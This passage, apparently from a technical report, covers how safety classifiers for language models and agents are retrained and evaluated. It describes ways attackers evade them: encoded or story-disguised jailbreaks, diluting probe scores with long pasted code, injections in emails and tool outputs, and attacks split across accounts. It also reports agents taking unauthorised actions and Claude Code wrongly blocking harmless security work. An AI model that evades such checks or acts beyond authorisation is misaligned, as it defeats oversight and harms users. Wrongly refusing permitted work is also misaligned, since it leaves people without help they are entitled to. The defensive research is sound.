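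The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC (the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) of 0.996 with the random split and 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17% when it had not. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and removing features that identified a dataset, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

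Narrow detectors can do much better. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested one that detects only attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. It caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training data and raised no false alarms. But the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the training ones, so this result doesn't show how the detector would handle harmless prompts from new users. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a stricter design, with one test set that combines attacks from a new source with harmless prompts that look like attacks. To check whether retraining has worked, an operator needs to test on both unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar harmless prompts.

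### A monitor for unfamiliar jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail on entirely new techniques, so they built a second system that judges a prompt by its effect. It has four steps:

1. Keep only exchanges in which the main model's answer looks harmful to OpenAI's moderation service.
2. Have a language model separate the reusable part of the prompt from the harmful request inside it.
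3. Put ten other harmful requests into the reusable part, each for a different kind of harm, and send the results to a small language model.
4. Flag the prompt if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

The last step filters out prompts that work for only one request, since their answers tend to repeat the same kind of harm whatever the monitor inserts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. That is worse than the self-trained detector, but the order reversed on attacks from two programs that write jailbreaks automatically, neither of which was in the training data:

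| Attack program | Caught by the monitor | Caught by the self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

These percentages include only attacks that produced harmful answers. The monitor has to wait for such an answer, so it can't prevent the first successful attack. By design, it also misses single-purpose jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues let the monitor correct the detector automatically. Recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, while the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. On a service with a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, that would catch one more jailbreak a day and wrongly flag about 1,000 more messages. The monitor is more useful for showing new techniques to an analyst, who can then generate variants from a few confirmed examples and add them to the training data.

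### A rule for the calendar

If drift is steady, an operator can choose a schedule by balancing two costs, which *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls the retraining cost and the staleness cost. Suppose each retraining costs c, and the harm from an outdated classifier grows by a dollars per week for every week since the last one. After t weeks the harm is running at a·t per week. Over a cycle of T weeks it adds up to aT²/2, or aT/2 per week on average. The average weekly cost is therefore

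c/T + aT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/a)

With c = $20,000 and a = $2,500, T is 4 weeks. The costs around that point are:

| Weeks between retrainings | Retraining, per week | Harm from drift, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $1,250 | $21,250 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
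| 4 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 8 | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 16 | $1,250 | $20,000 | $21,250 |

A rough estimate of a is good enough, because retraining at half or twice the best interval adds only 25% to the total. The miss rate of the unchanged detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* rose by about 0.14 percentage points a week. On a service that receives 7,000 jailbreaks a week, this would mean about ten more misses each week than the week before. If each miss did about $260 of harm, a would be $2,500. The harm per miss is hard to estimate because successful jailbreaks have no market price and the harm they do varies enormously.

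Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the general problem, in which performance need not decline in a straight line. Let e be the cost of one mistake, N the number of predictions in each period and r the number of retrainings. They define α = c/(e·N), which compares the cost of one retraining with the cost of getting everything wrong for a period. The total to minimise is

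e·N·(α·r + the sum of the error rates in all periods)

They also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If one more period of training data never changes the error rate by more than L, the best schedule over H periods has at most H − √(α/L) retrainings. For a year of monthly decisions with α = 0.1 and L = 0.001, the limit is 12 − 10 = 2 retrainings.

Regol and colleagues choose retraining dates by fitting a simple regression to the results of past models, often only 10 to 20 of them, and forecasting how the current model and possible replacements will perform. Their method had a lower overall cost than existing ones on seven datasets. It needs true labels from each period, which an operator would have to get by sampling live traffic, and its forecasts rely on past trends, so they can't predict a new jailbreak.

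The simple rule has the same weakness. Suppose a new public jailbreak does $10,000 of harm a day until the operator blocks it. On a four-week schedule, the next retraining is two weeks away on average, by which time the harm has reached $140,000. If the operator instead notices the jailbreak after two days and retrains in one more, the harm is $30,000 and the extra retraining costs $20,000, for a total of $50,000. Shortening the schedule is a poor substitute because cutting the average wait to one day would mean retraining every two days, which would cost $70,000 a week even when no new jailbreak appeared.

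### Retraining on an alarm

The alternative is to retrain when a monitor detects a change. Leong tested a common kind of monitor, which compares a classifier's latest 100 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raises an alarm if the distributions differ too much. It detected 86.8% of the changes, after about 40 messages on average. But the test streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far more abrupt change than a normal attack causes. If a jailbreak accounts for 500 of a million daily messages, a window of 100 usually contains none of them. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* also identifies this dilution of harmful prompts among harmless ones as a central difficulty in monitoring prompts in batches.

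A monitor that tracks the distribution of a classifier's scores also raises alarms when nothing is wrong. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed production traffic until Leong recalibrated the monitor. Scores may change only because many students have started using the system. The monitor may also miss a jailbreak that scores as low as ordinary chat, because the distribution barely changes. Regol and colleagues found that schedules based on drift alarms lead to retraining far too often when retraining is expensive.

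Other monitors check the text itself. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor of the same name, built with the toll-road company Transurban, that updates itself when a prompt lies far from its training data. This approach suits attacks that look strange. In their test, Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding text. AdaptiveGuard usually needed only two small updates to adapt to a new attack. But harmful requests in ordinary language don't trigger it. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation, and it raised no alarm and never adapted.

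Ming and colleagues describe a competing system that has run on live traffic at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, since April 2026. Staff start each retraining after confirming a new threat, which may come from a customer, a security forum or the company's own attack tests. Software also looks for groups of at least 30 messages that are unlike the training data, and staff decide whether each group is harmful or a new harmless use.

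Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system keeps more of those the current classifier gets wrong. A typical round takes 16 hours, including about two hours of human work and six of training. A harder round takes 24 hours. Doing the same work by hand took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, about one every four days, and failed only on an attack in a language with little available text. These times are measured from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they exclude how long it went unnoticed.

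The errors that prompted these rounds of retraining included both missed harmful requests and false positives. On Sangfor's test of gambling requests, drawn mostly from production traffic, the original classifier caught 43% of the harmful ones. On role-play, it caught 97% but also flagged 67% of the harmless messages. After retraining, recall was 98% or higher on both tests and the false positive rate was below 2%. These tests cover the threats that prompted the retraining and don't show what attackers tried next.

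Scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining work best together. Scheduled retraining handles slow drift that no monitor flags, and retraining after a person confirms an alarm handles sudden attacks. If automation cut the cost of a retraining from $20,000 to $5,000, the best interval in the example would fall from four weeks to two.

### What an update can break

Every retraining can also make a classifier worse. The best-known problem is that the classifier forgets old attacks. Both Piet and colleagues and Ming and colleagues guard against this by retraining on all the data collected so far, but the data keeps growing, so each retraining takes more computation. Sangfor slows the growth by keeping only 50% to 70% of the examples from each round. It also starts each round from the same base model, so staff can discard a bad version without carrying its errors forward.

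Sangfor deploys a new version only if its F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and no more than 0.05 below the previous version's on every earlier threat. F1 on an old threat could therefore in principle fall by 0.30 over six rounds, but on the first threat it fell only from 0.967 to 0.962 over five further rounds. The rule doesn't cover general test sets, and on OpenAI's moderation test set F1 dropped from 0.778 to 0.738 in one round before recovering to 0.770 in the next.

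Average scores can also hide negative flips, which are texts that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that they are widespread when developers update language classifiers. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of them after retraining on old and new data together, the method that protects against forgetting. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can also make a model less robust. The new model may still catch a harmful text but miss a disguised version that the old model caught.

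Retraining can break a developer's product even when the false positive rate stays the same, and weekly retraining creates this risk 52 times a year. Suppose the old and new classifiers each flag 1,000 harmless messages a day, but only half of these are the same messages. The new classifier then blocks 500 messages a day that the old one would have allowed. If they come from one developer whose product sends the same form letter to the model all day, that product stops working when the new classifier is deployed.

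Comparing the old and new versions on saved traffic before the switch helps to find prompts whose classification flips. Numbered versions, and a period in which developers can stay on the old one, give developers time to test their own prompts, although those who stay also keep the old version's blind spots. These checks take staff time. At Sangfor, engineering is no longer the bottleneck, so the pace of updates now depends on how fast new threats appear and how fast updates pass release review. An emergency patch for a public jailbreak may justify a shorter review, but a routine monthly update seldom does.

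## Long documents, tool outputs and agents, 2025 to 2026

A company knows in advance when it will let users upload files or give its assistant a web browser, whereas new threats arrive without warning. After such a change, a safety classifier built for short chat messages starts receiving contracts, web pages, source code, server logs and screenshots. It may also have to follow an agent, a language model that works through a task by calling other programs, over a hundred steps or more.

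Some classifiers can't read all of the documents and tool outputs that agents handle. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen small classifiers that screen text for agents. Their limits ranged from 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, and in the tests most of them ignored anything past their limit. A classifier that ignores everything after 512 tokens misses all but the first page of a contract. Text-only classifiers also can't read screenshots.

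### One agent task, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to compare the catering quotes in her inbox and order the cheapest. A classifier could check the text at each step:

| Text | Who wrote it | What to check for |
|---|---|---|
| "Compare the quotes and order the cheapest" | The manager | Harmful request |
| Emails and price lists from the inbox | Caterers, or anyone who emails her | Prompt injection |
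| A caterer's web page, as text or a screenshot | The caterer, or anyone who can post a review | Prompt injection |
| Instructions to a second agent that checks for allergens | The first agent | Harmful output |
| The order form, with her card details | The first agent | Harmful output |
| The final summary | The first agent | Harmful output |

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material a model will read, to redirect the model. Emails and web pages reach an agent as tool outputs, the text a program returns when the agent calls it. The right label for a sentence now depends on who wrote it. "Send a copy of the invoice to this address" is an ordinary instruction from a manager, but in a stranger's email it may be an injection.

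Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks on the company's coding agent. A probe scans tool outputs and, if it finds a likely injection, adds a warning to the text the agent reads. A second classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so planted instructions and persuasive excuses can't influence it directly. The drawback is that it can't determine where details came from, such as whether the agent got the number of a job it is canceling from a search or made it up.

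When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks as if a person had asked for it. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over, while the user's request is still visible. It then checks the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

### Harmless documents that change the verdict

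Many assistants look up documents related to a question and paste them into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard model's verdict. The researchers added five related Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests from public benchmarks. Five guard models judged these requests, and 54,179 answers from eight language models, with and without the passages. Three of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were different sizes of GPT-oss, an open OpenAI model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

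The passages don't make a request any less harmful, so a reliable guard should give the same verdict with or without them. On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of requests and 8.4% of answers. About 72% of the changes on requests turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst. Its verdict changed on 24% of requests, and nine tenths of those changes were new misses, so adding Wikipedia text caused it to miss more than a fifth of the harmful requests. For answers, She and colleagues checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong.

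A single passage had most of the effect, so length was not the main cause. She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless requests that sound harmful. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts on these requests, but two thirds of the changes were corrections. Encyclopedia text apparently made requests look safer whether or not they were. An operator could try to compensate with a lower threshold, as it could for the language in the earlier example whose scores were all one point low. But some verdicts on harmful requests moved the other way, so a new threshold would fix only some of the errors.

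Two quick fixes helped little. Letting the larger GPT-oss model reason for longer reduced the rate of changes by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. The smaller one ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases, a failure Leong also found. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changes in most tests, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the changes on requests were new misses.

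The simplest protection is to show the guard model only the user's question and the main model's answer. The retrieved documents then need a separate classifier to check them for planted instructions. She et al. used only Wikipedia, and medical records or forum threads might push the guard model's verdicts in a different direction.

### Probes for very long prompts

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. An activation probe, like the one Anthropic uses to screen its traffic, takes these numbers as input. The probe adds little computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway, but a company that replaces the main model also has to train a new probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests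 for help with cyberattacks.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ, summed over tokens j = 1 to n

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that the probe flags any prompt that scores above 0, and that tokens in a harmful request score 4 on average while tokens in ordinary code score −1. A 200-token request on its own scores 4. If the user pastes 100,000 tokens of code after it, the average falls to −0.99 and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

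Kramár and colleagues tried several other designs:

- An attention probe learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average. In a long prompt, thousands of harmless tokens with small weights can still outweigh a few important ones.
- A MultiMax probe uses only the highest-scoring token for each of several sets of weights, so harmless text can't dilute the score.
- A rolling-window probe takes a weighted average of every ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest.
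- AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, generated about 2,500 designs. The two that the researchers selected had found solutions similar to MultiMax.

Using only the highest-scoring token creates the opposite problem from averaging. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The rolling window reduces this risk because one stray token is less likely to push the average of ten above the threshold.

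The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by surrounding real coding requests with code from public repositories, and hid attacks in long prompts in much the same way. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories. Except where the table says otherwise, the probes trained only on short prompts:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
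|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's best | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

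The simple average missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. Training on long prompts solved this but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for such prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. The rolling window did almost as well overall without long training examples, so Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests. All these rates depend on the threshold, which they set by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

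The new designs solved the length problem, but other problems remained. The rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several messages. The training data contained only 41 attacks of this kind, so more examples might help. The probe also missed 42% of disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defense. The tests covered only prompts, so they don't show whether a probe could stop an agent halfway through a harmful task.

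A language model used as a classifier handled disguised and multi-turn attacks better than a probe, but costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe's result in clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. Google has since added misuse probes to public versions of Gemini.

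### Classifiers for tool outputs

Many tool outputs are short, but a classifier that can read long prompts may still fail on them because of their format. Liu collected harmless tool outputs by replaying the correct steps for tasks in two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and messaging) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). PIGuard, a widely used detector, flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change. A task usually involves several outputs, so if the agent stopped at every flag, 59.8% of tasks would fail.

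With n outputs and a false positive rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

if the alarms are independent. A rate of 0.1% might suit a chat product, but it would interrupt almost one in ten sessions with 100 tool outputs. At 1%, it would interrupt 63% of them.

Liu also planted instructions in the outputs and measured how many each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The table adds results on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers:

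| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's developers trained it on more than a thousand BIPIA texts, which explains its first score. They also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the rest, so training on the wording did not help. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of these attacks but did contain other instructions inside documents and tool outputs. An operator who refreshes red-team data for an agent should therefore place each new attack inside realistic tool outputs.

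Changing the format of tool outputs can also reduce false alarms with little effort. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate at its normal threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it detected about as many attacks as before. But with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it still detected only 3.0% of attacks.

These attacks all came from public benchmarks, and many contain obvious commands to the model. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests a harder case, using pairs of professional emails that differ only in one clause, which in one version claims authority over the agent. Prompt Guard 2 distinguished the two versions with an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks to the tricks people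 use to deceive employees. Detecting such an attack is then as hard as detecting a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context to do so.

### Security work that resembles an attack

Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions about cybersecurity. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the rolling-window probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security requests, such as questions about how a past breach happened, and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the security requests and 19.7% of the conversations. The published percentages imply samples of about 150 requests and 60 conversations, but the gap between security traffic and ordinary prompts is too wide to be chance.

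Kramár and colleagues accepted this gap. When they set thresholds, they gave false alarms on security questions one twenty-fifth the weight of false alarms on ordinary traffic. This makes sense if few users work in security, but their share can grow quickly once a company sells a coding agent. SC Media, citing The Register, reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 that Claude Code had blocked apparently harmless work, including teaching material on cybersecurity. The complaints don't show how common such errors were.

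Retraining can't fully solve this, because a request for a working exploit may come from a penetration tester or a thief. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* uses information about the sender instead. Anyone can ask its generally available models to review code or fix known flaws, but the classifiers may interrupt work such as malware analysis. Security professionals can apply for access with fewer blocks, and Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. Harmful requests should be rarer among verified users, which justifies a higher blocking threshold for them as long as their accounts aren't stolen.

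### Harm spread over several requests

Some harm becomes visible only over many messages, as in the long conversations about distress that OpenAI described. A classifier that reads the whole session can catch such harm if all the messages are in that session. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that an ordinary monitor caught nearly all simulated cyberattacks split into steps within one session, but only about 20% when the steps came from separate accounts.

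Real attackers have also split their work into small tasks that looked defensive. Brown and colleagues summarise one such campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets. Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also argues that monitors need memory across users.

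Brown and colleagues built a monitor with such a memory:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software groups the request with similar ones from all accounts.
3. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, or a single request scores high, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.
4. The language model decides whether to refuse the new request.

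This resembles Clio's clustering, but it runs while the agents are working. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, since the language model reads so few of them. The researchers mixed simulated attacks with harmless traffic and compared the two monitors:

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
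| 10 | With memory | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The memory helps, but 1.47% is a high false positive rate for a live service. With a million harmless conversations a day, the monitor would wrongly interrupt 14,700, about fifteen times what Anthropic's refusal target of 0.1% would allow. Real campaigns are probably much rarer than 1 conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. The monitor also needs text from many accounts, which providers don't have for customers with zero-retention agreements.

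A monitor can also flag a campaign at the wrong time. A flag on an innocent first step may be luck, and a flag after the last step comes too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore counts a flag only if it falls within a "harm window".

### Limits on what an agent may do

All these remedies depend on recognising harm in text. OpenAI notes that a browser agent may encounter planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums or any web page. Fortune (2025) reported that the company doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely. OpenAI therefore also limits what an agent can do if an attack succeeds.

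An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that causes harm. The catering agent has to read strangers' emails, but it doesn't have to send card details to an address it has never used before. ChatGPT has a similar check for links. If opening a link would send information from the conversation to a third party, ChatGPT either blocks the link or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

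Confirmation works only if people read what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's action classifier stopped 89%. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. But testers who had already answered more prompts were less likely to catch the dangerous command, which is a good reason to ask for confirmation rarely.

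The action classifier checks actions in stages to keep costs down. It doesn't check file reading or code editing within the project. For other actions, a fast first stage gives a one-word verdict, and only flagged actions go to a second stage that reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. Together, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had taken actions the user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

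At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. But a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the task, so a false alarm often leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs tested the whole system against prompt injection. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so this result provides little evidence about the classifiers. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because automatic review of its actions cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later got past auto mode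 in three of five runs. The attack, which the evaluation had not included, used steps that each looked reasonable on their own.

A company about to launch an agent should therefore start with fixed limits on the worst actions, since these still work when every classifier misses the attack. Their main drawback is that the agent can do less or has to ask more often. A probe for long prompts adds almost no computation, and a small classifier for tool outputs adds one light check per output, but both need training examples in the formats the agent will handle. Classifying whole sessions takes more computation because the text keeps growing, so a lightweight first stage makes sense. Monitoring across accounts adds little delay for most users, but at the false positive rates reported so far, it is better suited to choosing cases for human review than to refusing requests automatically.

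## Classifiers on frontier models after launch, 2025 to 2026

On the strongest models, a classifier that misses a single harmful request can allow more harm than one that misses thousands of insults, so developers have to train classifiers against attacks they haven't seen yet. They also replace these models every few months and revise what the models may help with, and either change can make a classifier less accurate. Anthropic has published the most about how it handles these problems.

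### A classifier trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a written list of what a classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the first part covers subjects such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and the second covers subjects such as high-school chemistry. They turned the rules into training data in four steps:

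1. A language model without safety training writes requests on every subject in both parts, and then answers them.
2. Other programs reword and translate these texts and disguise them with known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks.
4. The researchers add harmless texts from outside contractors, then train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

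The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop the main model mid-sentence. None of the harmless texts came from live traffic, which protects users' privacy but means the classifier doesn't process real traffic until after launch.

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. The targets were ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one submitted a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

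Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version with narrower rules that covered only chemical weapons and a much longer list of harmless subjects. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds missing from its training data, compared with 14% for the main model alone. Running the system took 23.7% more computation. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

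The two results come from different systems. The human attackers tested only the version that refused nearly half of all traffic, not the practical one. The choice of rules also makes a large difference. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, more than four times the added refusals with the chemical rules.

Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial protection helps, because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all of N steps is

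0.6ᴺ

which is 0.6% for ten steps. This assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, a jailbreak that works on one step probably works on similar ones, so the attacker's real chances would be better than that.

### Cutting the cost of screening

In later tests, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that got past this pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues responded with the exchange classifier, then looked for ways to run it with less compute. Their final design was the production system, which starts with a probe. The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

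| System | Computation, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

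The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone. To measure its refusal rate, Anthropic ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 and recorded its verdicts without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about 500 per million, some of them correctly.

The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker. If it had been only as robust as the oldest one, the red-teamers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Bounty hunters also miss some jailbreaks. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the bounty program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

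OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. When students return in the autumn and ask more biology questions, this drift should send more traffic to OpenAI's expensive second stage and raise its running costs. Anthropic's costs should rise less, but its first stage may miss an unfamiliar kind of attack that a subject filter would have sent to the second stage.

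### Replacing the model behind the classifier

Developers can use an existing classifier that reads text with a new main model on launch day, but not an existing probe, because a probe depends on the main model's activations. In the new model, an activation that used to rise for text about nerve agents may rise for French grammar instead, which would make the probe's old weights useless.

In Anthropic's production system, this would upset both stages. If the probe is suspicious of an exchange, the second classifier reads it, and the system combines the two scores:

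final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

If both give a harmful exchange a score of 4, the combined score is 4. If the old probe instead gave it a 0 on a new model, the combined score would be only 1.8. The exchange would probably never receive a combined score, since a 0 might be too low for the probe to pass it on.

Training a new probe takes fairly little data and labeling effort. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training exchanges, and they took the labels from an existing classifier. They built one probe for Claude Sonnet 4 and another for Sonnet 4.5, but did not publish a test of the first probe on the second model. Such a test would show how much accuracy a developer loses by running the old probe on a new model until the new probe is ready. Since the developer has the new model first, the safest course is to delay the launch until the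 new probe works.

Text classifiers can also perform worse when the main model changes, although the decline is slower. If the new model writes longer answers or explains things in a different order, its answers look less like the ones in the classifier's training data. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers guarding different Claude models and assumed that the choice of model made little difference, because Sharma and colleagues had found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier. That assumption is reasonable for two models of the same period but less safe for a model released two years later.

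The new model may also make each miss more harmful. Disguising a request to get past a classifier often makes the main model less able to answer it. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A stronger model could lose just as much accuracy and still give useful answers.

Models are getting stronger in the areas that safety classifiers cover. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an exercise in which expert teams used Anthropic's models for difficult biology work. Graders estimated that the results achieved with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. A threshold that let through an acceptable amount of harm on one model may therefore be too high for the next, even if the classifier is just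 as accurate.

### A wide margin at launch

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of its new Mythos class of models, and gave access only to selected organisations. Less than three months later, it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The restricted version, Mythos 5, is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted.

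Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flag a request, a weaker model answers it, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. A false alarm therefore gives the user a worse answer instead of none, so Anthropic chose to flag far more requests than it needed to. It sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model, including ones that were almost certainly harmless.

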